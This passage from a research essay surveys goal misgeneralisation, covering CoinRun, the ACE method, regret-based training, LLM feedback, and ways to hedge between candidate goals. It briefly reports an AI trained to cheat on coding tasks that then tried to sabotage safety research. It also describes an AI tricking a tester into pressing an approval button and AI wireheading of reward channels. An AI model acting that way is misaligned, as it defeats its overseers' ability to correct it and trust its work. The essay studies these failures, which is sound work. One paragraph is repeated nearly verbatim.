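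This limitation is more serious when the feature is happiness. In the benchmark, the face and the word are both visible, so an image can show them in conflict. With a convincing actor, "looks happy" and "is happy" may never conflict in anything the program can observe, and then no penalty on its classifiers will separate them. The developers would need data that shows the difference, such as recordings that continue after the director calls "cut" and the actor stops smiling. They would have no recordings of the effects of a technology that nobody has invented yet, such as a drug that produces contentment while erasing memory.

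## Does the method work for an agent that acts?

Armstrong's proposal is about agents, which pursue the wrong goal if they have learned it, so it matters whether a method that helps a classifier separate faces from words can also change what an agent does. Aligned AI tested this in 2023 with ACE, its algorithm for producing several interpretations of the same training data. The test used CoinRun, a simple video game in which agents had learned to run to the right although their designers wanted them to collect a coin.

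### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Armstrong and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal outside training) by comparing policies, where a policy is a rule that selects an action in every situation. Let R be the intended reward function and R′ a different one, and let π_R and π_R′ be policies that maximise them. E is the set of training environments and E′ the set of new ones. An agent with policy π misgeneralises if

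π ≈ π_R′ ≈ π_R in E

π ≈ π_R′ but not π ≈ π_R in E′

The agent acts like a maximiser of R′ in both sets, but in training a maximiser of R would have acted the same way.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, or to learn quickly how to. Otherwise the failure is one of ability. They tested an agent that earned points for visiting coloured spheres in a particular order. In training, a second player always took the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. They then replaced that player with one that took a wrong order. The agent kept following, even though it lost points at the wrong spheres and its observations included those losses. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. That was a failure of ability, and it did less damage, since an agent that does nothing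 scores about zero while the follower's score was negative.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the CoinRun case. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles. A program generates new levels, so memorising a few doesn't help. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still went skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

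Even in this simple game, at least three goals fitted the training data: getting the coin, going right and reaching the end wall. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it ran straight through all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to go right and the critic to value reaching the wall.

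Langosco and colleagues also proposed a test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all. It compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. The first assumes that the agent has some goal and averages over the possibilities, which gives the path a probability p_agent(τ). The second averages over fixed rules of movement that need not serve any goal, which gives p_device(τ). An agent that earns little reward has misgeneralised its goal if, on average,

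p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

In a small grid world, one agent kept heading for the place where its goal had been in training, and the test gave a 0.9999 probability that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was only 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. But the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun Langosco and colleagues had to judge the goal from the agent's behaviour.

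### ACE plays CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The ACE agent also trained on levels of this kind, and then went through five more steps:

1. It explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places, mainly moving right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps. It received no reward there.
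2. ACE compared these images with situations that had or hadn't earned a reward in training. Each example combined two successive images with a grey bar whose shade showed the agent's action.
3. ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
4. A person looked at two images, each showing a situation that scored highly on one of the candidates, and picked the one that showed the intended goal.
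5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with random coins, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

In a second version, which Armstrong and colleagues call "prudent", the agent maximised the average of the candidates, and nobody chose between them. The researchers tested all the agents on 50,000 other levels with randomly placed coins. The baseline was a program that learned nothing and switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down.

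| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, keeps moving right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The gains over the baseline, given in percentage points, are more informative than the raw rates because an agent that runs to the right hits many coins by accident. The standard agent's gain doesn't show that it had learned to look for coins, since avoiding monsters and pits would also let it reach more coins. Armstrong and colleagues describe the best ACE agent as a more than fourfold improvement on the standard agent. Its gain was more than four times as large, but it collected only about a fifth more coins.

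### Did ACE solve the problem?

*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* concludes that ACE could scale to a full solution. In a press release titled *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, Aligned AI claimed that ACE works out that it should go for the coin "just as a human would".

The improvement is probably real. With 50,000 test levels, luck in the choice of levels could account for only a few tenths of a point. The agents' behaviour is also evidence of an improvement. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another, the standard agent stayed on the left because of monsters ahead, while the ACE agent went straight to a coin it could reach before the monsters did. But these are selected examples, and the paper gives one rate for each agent without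 reporting how much the rates varied between training runs.

The best result, a gain of 16.20 points, also depended on a person choosing the goal. Without that choice, the gain was 9.92 points. Kahn (2023) reported the 72% rate in the *Fortune* article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI* without mentioning the human choice, and wrote that ACE tests which objective best accounts for the new data. Yet the 50 unrewarded levels could show only that reaching the coin and reaching the end were different, not that the designers wanted the coin. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that the agent would eventually make the choice itself, but left this for later papers.

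Making one choice takes a person little effort when there are two candidates and a picture makes the difference obvious. Neither condition is likely to hold for the happy videos. A picture that scored highly on "make people happy" and one that scored highly on "make videos of happy people" might both show a smiling face, so the person couldn't tell which reward function was which. There would also be far more than two candidates. In CoinRun, ACE didn't have to separate "go right" from "reach the wall", because neither was the intended goal.

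The best agent still missed the coin in 28.30% of the levels. Its estimate of the reward may have been wrong in some of them, or the agent may have run into a monster despite a correct estimate. The additional training was also very short, at 0.05% of the standard agent's 200 million steps. To separate these causes, we would need the score of an agent trained with real rewards for randomly placed coins, but Armstrong and colleagues do not give one.

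Their rates also aren't directly comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who counted how often the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. An agent killed by a monster on the way to the coin counts as a failure in the ACE experiment, but not as goal misgeneralisation in the original one. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are quite different from the original ones, and report that one of the original researchers considered their method reasonable.

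The unlabelled data were favourable too, because the coins lay in random places in all 50 exploratory levels and the agent met many cases in which the two goals conflicted. Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half as many examples, and that the company wanted ACE to find the right objective from the first unfamiliar case. A driverless car may need to do this, because it has to avoid even the first unusual pedestrian it meets.

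Outsiders could not check the result from the paper, which calls ACE proprietary and does not explain how ACE produces the two reward functions. A patent was pending at the time, according to Kahn. No independent replication seems to have been published. In a later paper, Daniels and colleagues explained how a version of ACE works, but their main tests didn't require an agent to learn new behaviour from an inferred reward.

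### Training in more varied situations

CoinRun has a simpler remedy. Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and more variety reduced it further. In those levels, an agent that ran past the coin earned nothing, so the rewards distinguished the two goals. Developers who can arrange this don't need ACE, but they have to know in advance which features to vary, or vary so many that the important ones are included.

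The variety also has to cover situations that the agent itself will create. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small grid world where monsters chased it. The agent could pick up shields, and when a monster hit a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappeared. In training runs of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was sensible. In test runs of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then went on collecting shields it no longer needed and gathered fewer apples. Training runs of 100 steps fixed this, because they included periods without monsters.

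In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the variety came too late. An agent earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. It learned continuously, and nobody reset its environment. At first it was so bad at chopping that any improvement earned it more points. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree, and it spent a long time earning almost no points before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, the agent wiped them out permanently.

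Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tried to find the informative situations automatically. Suppose a mouse earns a point for reaching some cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner of the maze in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores about 0.99 on average. Ordinary training may stop there, because the policy is within 0.01 of the best possible score. Their method uses regret instead, which for a policy π in a level θ is

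G(π; θ) = max V(π*; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected score and the maximum is over all policies π*. An adversary, which is a second program that picks the training levels, looks for the levels with the highest regret. For the mouse that always goes to the corner, those are the levels with the cheese somewhere else, where its regret is 1. The adversary therefore presents these levels over and over until the policy changes.

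Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent's average score on any mixture of the levels available to the adversary will be within ε of the best possible. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, because an agent that pursues the wrong goal can still come within ε of the best score if the informative levels make up at most a fraction ε of the training data.

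In the experiments, ordinary training failed in two of three maze games until about 10% of the levels were informative. In the third, 1% was enough. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every version of the regret method succeeded at 1%. The most advanced version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was informative. However, it was given the exact best score for each level, which developers rarely have. In a game about keys and chests, where the best score had to be estimated, training with the same adversary did worse than ordinary training.

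The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels the adversary finds. This is easy to ensure when the goal is cheese, but for the happy videos, the adversary would have to find the convincing actors, and someone would have to know that they were unhappy. ACE avoids this requirement because it needs no rewards in the new situations, but it then needs a person to choose between its candidates.

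### Letting a language model judge

A language model might be able to make that choice. Nait El Barj and Sautory tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), using a mouse that learned to find cheese in the upper right of a maze. They paused its training two-thirds of the way through and gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task and 300 records of the mouse's behaviour. In 80% of their queries, GPT-4 identified that the mouse had no way to distinguish the cheese from its location.

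Nait El Barj and Sautory then put the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places and recorded 158 attempts. GPT-4 judged which attempt was better in each of 1,800 pairs. It tended to pick whichever attempt came second, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. A second model learned to predict GPT-4's judgments, and its predictions became the mouse's reward for the rest of its training in the original mazes.

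They repeated the experiment with different sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training. The new reward improved the mouse's results in unfamiliar mazes for seven of the sizes and made no difference for three. It didn't help when the region was a single square, probably because the mouse finished its training in mazes where the cheese was always in that square, so the penalty for running to the corner without finding cheese never applied. ACE's agent did its additional training in levels where the goals conflicted, and this may matter as much as having the right reward function.

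GPT-4 couldn't solve the mazes itself, but it had learned from human text that a mouse in a maze is usually looking for the cheese. The experiment therefore still depended on a human contribution, which came through the language model. For a goal that people haven't written about, GPT-4's preference would be a guess.

### Earlier goals can persist

Training an agent on a better reward may not erase the goal it learned first. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve learned a single goal, such as a red cross. The other 96 learned one goal and then trained on a second. They then had each agent choose between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes the agent had never seen.

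The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, considering that nothing in training had rewarded any preference between two objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability that the agent would choose A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

In about 90% of the pairs that Brown and Young held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

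Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even when they played no part in the second goal. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, that feature became more valuable and the agent learned less about whatever was new. This could partly explain why the ACE agent missed so many coins, since it had spent most of its training learning to go right. Nobody has tested this explanation in CoinRun.

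Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It is therefore hard to guess in advance which feature an agent has learned to pursue. Brown and Young had some success predicting an agent's preferences from its training history, using a model with only a few parameters, but so far only for small mazes with simple objects.

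### Language models that act

Language models can show a simple form of the same failure. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), ten example dialogues in which the model evaluated expressions such as "j + o − 6" after getting the values of two unknown variables from the user. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given "6 + 2", which has none, it responded with "What's 6?" before answering. The examples were consistent both with asking only for missing values and with always asking at least one question first.

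A system that writes software or runs a business process takes many more actions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that a small difference between two goals can affect many of those actions before anyone notices. One remedy is to have a second model score each step, but every step can be correct and still serve the wrong goal. The survey notes that the evidence for this remedy comes mainly from mathematics, where steps can be checked one at a time.

 

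One remedy is to have a second model score each step of the work, but according to the survey, the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where steps can be checked one at a time. It is also possible for every step to be correct while the work as a whole serves the wrong goal.

Training on a narrow task can also change a language model's behaviour far outside it. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, described one case to Qureshi (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, and when researchers used it to help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. This isn't quite goal misgeneralisation, because the training was already faulty in rewarding cheating. But it makes candidate goals harder to list. Someone looking at the coding tasks might have thought of "solve the problem" and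 "pass the tests", but probably not of sabotaging safety research.

*Value generalisation 2: the missing hole in AIs' abilities*, a post that discusses models from 2026, still treats the general problem as unsolved, arguing that current systems extend their concepts badly unless people keep correcting them. It tests Claude Fable 5 with a variation on the story in which Diogenes mocked Plato's definition of a human as a featherless biped by holding up a plucked chicken. In the new version, Diogenes grips "a small pale fellow" by the neck and argues that he is too stupid to be human. The model replied that the fellow was clearly human and did not mention that he might be a chicken.

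This is weak evidence about language models, since many people would make the same mistake with that description. But it illustrates how an agent that relies on someone else's description of a situation may never receive the feature it needs to work out which goal to pursue. The ACE agent didn't face this difficulty in CoinRun, because its images showed both the coin and the end of the level.

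## What should an AI do when several interpretations remain?

If the search succeeds, an AI trained on the happy videos will have both R1 (make people happy) and R2 (make videos of happy people) on its list of candidates. Armstrong told AXRP that most of the problem would then be solved. Someone could tell the AI that R1 was the right goal, or the AI could act conservatively between the two. He claims the second option will turn out well if the AI applies suitable diminishing returns to all its candidates, though much depends on what counts as suitable.

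### Dividing a budget

Suppose the AI has B units of resources and spends x of them on people and B − x on videos. Each unit buys one unit of success at the goal it goes to. R1 has a weight of 0.01 and R2 a weight of 0.99. If the AI simply adds up the weighted successes, it maximises

0.01x + 0.99(B − x)

Moving a unit from people to videos always raises this total by 0.98, so the AI puts every unit into videos, just as it would if R1 were not on the list.

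Now let the AI add up logarithms, so that each doubling of success counts equally:

0.01 log x + 0.99 log(B − x)

An extra unit is worth 0.01/x if it goes to people and 0.99/(B − x) if it goes to videos. These are equal when x = 0.01B, so people get 1% of the budget. People always get something, because log x falls towards minus infinity as x approaches zero and no number of videos could offset that.

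A designer might prefer to avoid infinities and use log(1 + x) instead. The first unit spent on people is then worth only w, where w is the weight on R1, while the last unit spent on videos is worth (1 − w)/(B + 1). The AI spends something on people only if

w > 1/(B + 2)

With a weight w of 0.01, people get nothing until the budget B exceeds 98 units. After that they get w(B + 2) − 1 units. The table shows how much people get under four rules.

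| Rule | B = 50 | B = 1,000 | B = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear for both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log x for both | 0.5 | 10 | 10,000 |
| log(1 + x) for both | 0 | 9.02 | 9,999.02 |
| log x for people, square root for videos | 0.14 | 0.64 | 20.2 |

In the last row, both goals have diminishing returns, but returns on videos diminish more slowly, so people's share of the budget shrinks as the budget grows. When a reader raised this problem, Armstrong replied that the AI should renormalise the goals, rescaling them to be comparable. If both scores run from 0 to 1 over the largest budget, with log(1 + x) for people, the allocation to people rises from about 20 units to about 1,460, which is still far below 10,000.

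The choice between two similar functions, log(1 + x) and log x, could even decide whether people survive. Suppose there are 8 billion happy people, and the AI could use everything that keeps them alive to make more videos. With log(1 + x), losing them all lowers the AI's score by 0.01 × log(8 billion), or about 0.23 using natural logarithms. The AI would accept that loss for 26% more videos, whereas with log x it would not accept it for any number of videos.

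The weights matter too. If they came only from the earlier calculation with 1,000 labelled videos, R1 would have a weight of about 5 × 10⁻²⁵, so with log(1 + x), people would get nothing until the budget passed 2 × 10²⁴ units.

### Why not back the likeliest goal?

Armstrong thinks an AI can sometimes be right to pursue only one of its possible goals. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), he imagined a robot that earns points for time spent in either the left-hand or the right-hand square, but doesn't know which. Its best plan is to go to the likelier square and stay there, because going back and forth would waste turns in between. Somebody who cared only about the right-hand square could accept this rule in advance, as long as the robot was equally likely to end up choosing either square.

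He gave two main reasons why this reasoning often fails for human values. One is that these values aren't linear. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both, and a universe without people is a failure. The other is that the intended goal may predictably look less likely than its alternatives. Simple substitutes for what people want usually leave something out, so any preference for simplicity counts against the intended goal. In the happy videos example, R2 fits the labels at least as well as R1 whatever happens, so nobody who cared about R1 would agree in advance to choose whichever looked more likely.

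The alignment researcher Abram Demski was not persuaded that a mixture of goals solves the problem. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), he pointed out that a candidate's weight sets the rate at which the AI will trade it against the others, but doesn't reserve a share of the resources for it. Without further assumptions, only a goal with a weight of more than ½ is guaranteed any consideration. Even an AI that gives equal weight to making paperclips and staples has no reason to make both. It might look for an object that serves as both, but if such an object takes too much material to be worthwhile, the AI will make whichever of the two takes less.

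Armstrong replied that this holds only if the true goal is roughly linear in resources. If people's values include steep losses when something important disappears, and the AI knows this, it will avoid those losses. This is a good reply for the logarithms in the budget example, but it means the AI must learn both what people value and how that value changes with the amount. An AI can learn very little from videos of happy and sad people about how much worse it is to lose the last million happy people than the first.

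Demski preferred to look for overlap between the candidates. They all generalise from the same data, so it should be fairly hard to satisfy some of them while completely neglecting the others. In the example, the AI could film people who are really happy. If this produced as much happiness as spending the whole budget on people directly, even the linear AI would choose it, provided that it reduced the number of videos by less than about 1%. But computer-generated faces would probably be much cheaper than filming real people, so the reduction would probably be larger than that. In CoinRun, by contrast, a plain average of the two candidates improved the agent's score, probably because one route often served both goals fairly well.

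### Planning for the worst case

Another approach is to judge each plan by the lowest score it gets under any of the candidate interpretations. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed a version of this for hand-written reward functions. In their example, a robot has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. Its designer, Alice, never thinks about lava, so her reward function doesn't give it a sensible value. A robot that follows the function literally may drive straight through the lava.

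Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, to be read in the light of the places she had in mind. If w̃ stands for the weights she wrote down and w* for the weights she really has, the probability that she would write w̃ is proportional to

exp(β E[w* · φ])

where φ counts the features of the path the robot takes in the training environment when it follows w̃, E is the average over such paths, and β says how good a designer Alice is. There was no lava in training, so a function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour as hers. The robot therefore can't tell whether she hates lava, likes it or doesn't care.

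Knowing this is not enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the direct route takes three steps and crosses one cell of lava, a detour takes seven steps, and the robot loses a point for every step. Three equally likely candidates score the lava at +10, 0 and −10. The direct route then scores 7, −3 or −13, for an average of −3. The detour scores −7 under all three. A robot that maximises the average score therefore drives through the lava, while one that maximises the worst-case score takes the detour.

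*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to define the worst case. The robot can find the worst candidate for a whole path or separately for each state along it. The second method is stricter. If one candidate scores two successive states 1 and 0 and another scores them 0 and 1, the path is worth 1 to both, but taking the worst score in each state gives 0. The robot can also compare every state with a familiar baseline. Otherwise, a candidate that happened to score everything 1,000 points lower than the others would always be the worst and would decide every choice.

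A milder rule is to be cautious only where the candidate interpretations conflict. In one test by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, some cells registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on another. The literal robot went to those cells, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors identified. Armstrong has suggested a similar rule for splintering, in which the AI becomes more conservative as its natural interpretations diverge. An AI with R1 and R2 would freely film people who were really happy but hesitate to spend much on anything that was valuable under only one of them. The drawback is that it would also hesitate over most improvements, because its interpretations could conflict over a useful new bridge just as they could over lava.

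In the budget example, maximising the worst case divides the resources equally between people and videos, since any other split leaves one goal with less than half. This is much better for people than 1%. But the rule ignores the weights, so even an absurd third candidate, such as one about the moons of Jupiter, would get a third of the budget.

Armstrong objected to the rule for a related reason in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). He divided the things people might care about into ordinary goods, which can be traded against one another; necessities, without which the goods are worth nothing; and potential disasters, such as suffering. Suppose the AI knows of a trillion trillion possible necessities, of which only one is real. The worst-case rule treats the loss of any of them as the loss of everything. If one is already lost, the AI will give up almost all the ordinary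 goods for a tiny chance of restoring it, even though it was almost certainly never a necessity. A weighted average would give its loss a weight of only one in a trillion trillion.

Armstrong concluded that any good argument for the worst-case rule can be used to improve the average instead. If the average leads to a problem, designers can ask how bad it is and add a penalty of that size. In the lava example, they might believe that unfamiliar terrain is more likely to wreck a robot than to please its owner, and change the candidates to +10, 0 and −1,000. The averaging robot would then take the detour too. This seems right in principle, but it requires designers to know which penalties to add. The worst-case rule is most attractive to people who suspect they don't know this, and Armstrong accepted that it might be safer in practice for that reason.

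Even a well-designed average of the candidate interpretations goes wrong if a variable is missing. Leaving out the right candidate usually does more damage than weighting the candidates badly. Armstrong noted, for example, that if an AI's goal includes only world GDP and human survival, no function of those two will make it care about happiness.

In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a different worst case, based on regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible score. Their method looks for the training levels where regret is highest. They found that plain worst-case scores work less well when some levels offer little reward to any agent, presumably because those levels set the minimum whatever the agent does. The same idea could be applied to candidate goals by measuring how far each goal's score falls short of the best it could have been. In the budget example this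 again gives an equal split, and adding a constant to one candidate no longer changes the result. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues vary the levels rather than the goals, and they left for future work the case where the goal itself is underspecified in the rare levels where the candidates disagree.

### Asking a person

When candidates disagree, the simplest remedy is to ask somebody. If the linear AI with weights of 0.01 and 0.99 doesn't ask, it spends its whole budget, B, on videos and has an expected score of 0.99B. With a reliable answer it would score B, so it should ask whenever the question costs less than 1% of the budget. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention research on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and consult an expert at a cost.

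In CoinRun, one human choice between two pictures improved the result considerably. But Armstrong told AXRP in 2022 that asking a person is only a "practical stopgap" for the systems of the time. He said that people who thought his proposal relied on human feedback to settle ambiguities were misreading it. Feedback works while the AI is much less intelligent than the person who gives it, but he expected it to fail eventually. The gap in intelligence has narrowed a great deal since then.

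One difficulty is deciding when to trust the answer. Armstrong observed that an AI could easily tell when people's feedback was reliable if it already knew their real values, but then it wouldn't need to ask. Another difficulty is that the AI can influence the answer. In Armstrong's example, a tester presses a button when an AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI tricks the tester into pressing it. Asking about R1 and R2 has the same problem, because the AI could try to get the person to say it chose correctly. And if, as Cohen and colleagues argued, an AI can't tell from its rewards what people had in mind, there is little reason to think it could tell from their answers.

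Armstrong's long-term alternative is for the AI to work out what feedback people would give under better conditions. He acknowledged that this is another extrapolation, so it can fail in the same ways as the one it is meant to check.

### Too many candidates

Real world-models contain far more than two possible goals, so the important quantity is the combined weight of all the versions of R1 that lead to happiness. A reader of Armstrong's post about the happy videos argued that even that total could be tiny, because the number of possible goals grows much faster than the number of good ones whenever a detail matters to people.

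Suppose, as a simple model, that the training data leave k yes-or-no questions about people's lives undecided, such as whether they keep their memories, and that the candidate goals are evenly divided on each. A goal is good only if it is right on all k questions. The share of good candidates is then 1/2ᵏ, however many harmless questions, such as the colour of the walls, are also undecided. That is about one in 1,000 with 10 questions that matter, and about one in a trillion with 40. The reader added that even harmless details can do damage, since they spread the same training data over a larger space and leave more candidates that fit.

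Using logarithms makes the result less severe, because a small share of a very large budget might still be more than people have today. The model is also too pessimistic in assuming an even split. Simplicity and the training data will favour some answers, and a goal that gets one question wrong may still do people some good.

On the AXRP podcast, Armstrong compared the problem to physics. The number of possible arrangements of atoms in a room grows very quickly with the number of atoms, but physicists cope by working with averages. The comparison is reassuring only if the differences between candidate interpretations average out as the motions of atoms do. A goal that is wrong only about consciousness is still badly wrong, and nobody has estimated how many questions of this kind the data leave open, so this objection is hard to dismiss.

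### Goals that flip

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a sharper version of the objection. The blockchain that records Bitcoin transactions gets longer almost every day, so the world keeps reaching states that no training data covered. Suppose Filan wants his bank balance to be high. An AI could extrapolate that he always will, or that he wants it to be high until the blockchain reaches a certain length and low from then on. After that point, the two extrapolations share no outcome that the AI could choose as a compromise.

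Armstrong agreed that concepts splinter constantly in this sense. He recommended ignoring arbitrary flips, as people ignore "grue" when they reason about emeralds. If Filan planned to turn against money on a certain date, his behaviour or conversation would probably show some sign of it. Without one, the strange possibilities should cancel out, because for every extrapolation in which he suddenly cares less about money, there is another in which he suddenly cares more.

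Filan asked why the average would not come to zero. The average depends on which possibilities the AI treats as equally likely. Let v be the value of human life until today. If tomorrow's value is equally likely to be 0 or 2v, the average is v and nothing changes. If it is equally likely to be v or −v, the average is 0 and the AI becomes indifferent to whether people live. Calculating the average doesn't show which pair is right, so the AI needs a prior, meaning initial probabilities for the different extrapolations.

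Armstrong offered three sources for a rule against sudden reversals in values. Such reversals are more complicated to describe, although he didn't want to rely too heavily on that. Other human values hardly ever reverse without a reason. And people say they don't want their values to work that way, which is a preference about preferences. If necessary, a programmer could add the rule by hand and test whether it helped. He thought programmers often build in such judgments without noticing, as when they write a filter that treats any article written as a list as likely clickbait.

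These are sensible grounds for expecting Filan to go on wanting money. They don't help as much with his underlying question of how the AI should tell an irrelevant new feature from a vital one. He contrasted a longer blockchain with a change that switched off everybody's consciousness, neither of which occurred in training. If the AI lets unfamiliar possibilities cancel out, it handles the blockchain correctly, but the robot that averaged +10 and −10 for lava did the same and drove into it. If the AI plans for the worst whenever something is new, it avoids the lava but can't act once the blockchain grows. Armstrong said that human judgment is very clear about which features matter, and the AI needs some of that judgment.

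### Opposed goals

The worst candidates to include are those that reward what people most want to avoid. Armstrong said that a goal of making paperclips combines easily with human flourishing, since a large universe has room for both, but a goal that rewards extreme suffering does not. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, he applied the same point to keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. Negative utilitarianism might favor a world with no people, because it would contain no suffering, but that world would be the greatest loss by the standard of keeping people happy.

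The sum of logarithms gives every candidate a share of the budget in proportion to its weight, however small. This protects R1, but it would also protect a candidate that rewarded human suffering. With a weight of 0.001, that candidate would get a thousandth of the budget. The worst-case rule avoids this, but if a plan scores +v under one candidate and −v under another, the best worst case is zero, so the AI leaves things as they are. Armstrong described the conservative mixture as a "placeholder" for a better method, and accepted that an AI would have to filter out crazy candidates before mixing the rest.

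Goals can also conflict when neither is malicious. Suppose every unit spent on videos reduces people's happiness by 0.05 units, for example by using up land. The linear AI still spends everything on videos, and happiness falls to −0.05B. An AI that adds logarithms, taking the logarithm of happiness after the damage, spends about 5.7% of its budget on people. Most of that offsets the damage, and happiness ends up at 0.01B, the same as before.

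Armstrong was more pessimistic. He wrote that diminishing returns soften a conflict in which progress on one goal makes the other harder, but can't solve one in which progress on the first directly sets back the second. The example suggests that they may solve the second kind if the AI can buy repairs and measures happiness itself instead of its spending on happiness. An AI that counted only its spending would report that 1% went to people, while leaving them worse off than if it had done nothing.

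### A formula for wireheading

R1 would do much better in the calculations if R2 were not on the list. Armstrong hoped to remove R2 with what he called a syntactic definition of wireheading, a formula that could identify a wireheading goal without information about what people value. He reasoned that such a goal captures the measurement of the reward, which is a small and simple part of the universe, while the intended goal concerns a much larger part. In 2022 he gave 40% odds that a sufficiently clear formula exists.

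The idea goes back to Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), which considers an AI that controls the weather and has the task of raising air pressure. The AI is wireheading if it rewrites its reward counter, resets the world's barometers, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the result is terrible but isn't wireheading, because the pressure really has risen. Armstrong therefore defined wireheading as manipulating a narrow measurement channel so that it no longer measures the intended goal.

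Some cases are borderline, since the domes could grow until they merged into a single dome around the planet, which would no longer be wireheading. One reader replied that such cases don't matter much in practice, because no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes.

A more serious difficulty is that the definition refers to the goal the channel was meant to measure. If two AIs are competing for the highest score in a game and nobody cares how they get it, seizing control of the score is not wireheading. In a separate post, Armstrong wrote that there is "no natural category called 'wireheading'", only wireheading relative to some desired goal. That is hard to reconcile with a formula that needs no knowledge of values, and may be why he put the odds below a half.

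Even a good formula based on size might miss the case he wanted it for. An AI that plays one cheerful recording into its own camera has manipulated a narrow channel, but one that fills the universe with videos has changed the world on an enormous scale, much as the carbon dioxide did. So the formula could exclude the first and leave R2 on the list. It would probably also leave "make people look happy", which changes as many people as R1 does.

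Keeping an AI away from its own reward signal would prevent the narrow kind of wireheading without any formula, but *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* points out that common training methods are moving away from this separation. In some, a language model criticises its own answers to produce training data, or refines them according to its own assessment, which gives it potential control over the signal it learns from. Removing this control would still leave the model unable to determine whether the signal had been about people or about videos.

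### Is hedging a kind of grounding?

Another reader of Armstrong's post thought it didn't even partly solve symbol grounding. The reader wrote that if the argument works, it shows that symbol grounding is not a problem for value alignment in the first place.

The budget example supports part of this. An AI that spends 1% on people and 99% on videos hasn't found out what its reward was about, because it would divide the budget the same way if the developers had wanted videos. Similarly, if a traveller can't tell whether "gavagai" means a rabbit or a cooked meal and brings both, the speaker gets what she asked for, but the traveller still doesn't know what the word means.

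However, the traveller has to know what rabbits and meals are. Similarly, spending on R1 helps people only if the variable that R1 refers to tracks their happiness. If it tracks smiles, the AI will spend the 1% on smiles, and using logarithms or worst-case planning won't reveal the mistake. Hedging can therefore let the AI act without deciding which of several features its reward stood for, but those features must already be grounded.

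## Can this be done without a theory of human psychology?

Armstrong claims that nobody would have to define happiness or describe the mind that has it, because the AI's world-model would supply whatever the examples of happy people left out. That might include the fact that people cry at weddings, or that a waiter may smile because it is part of the job. Armstrong admitted that the happy videos greatly simplify the task of defining "happy". Still, the idea isn't far-fetched, because small children learn the word from examples, and few parents could give them a theory of happiness.

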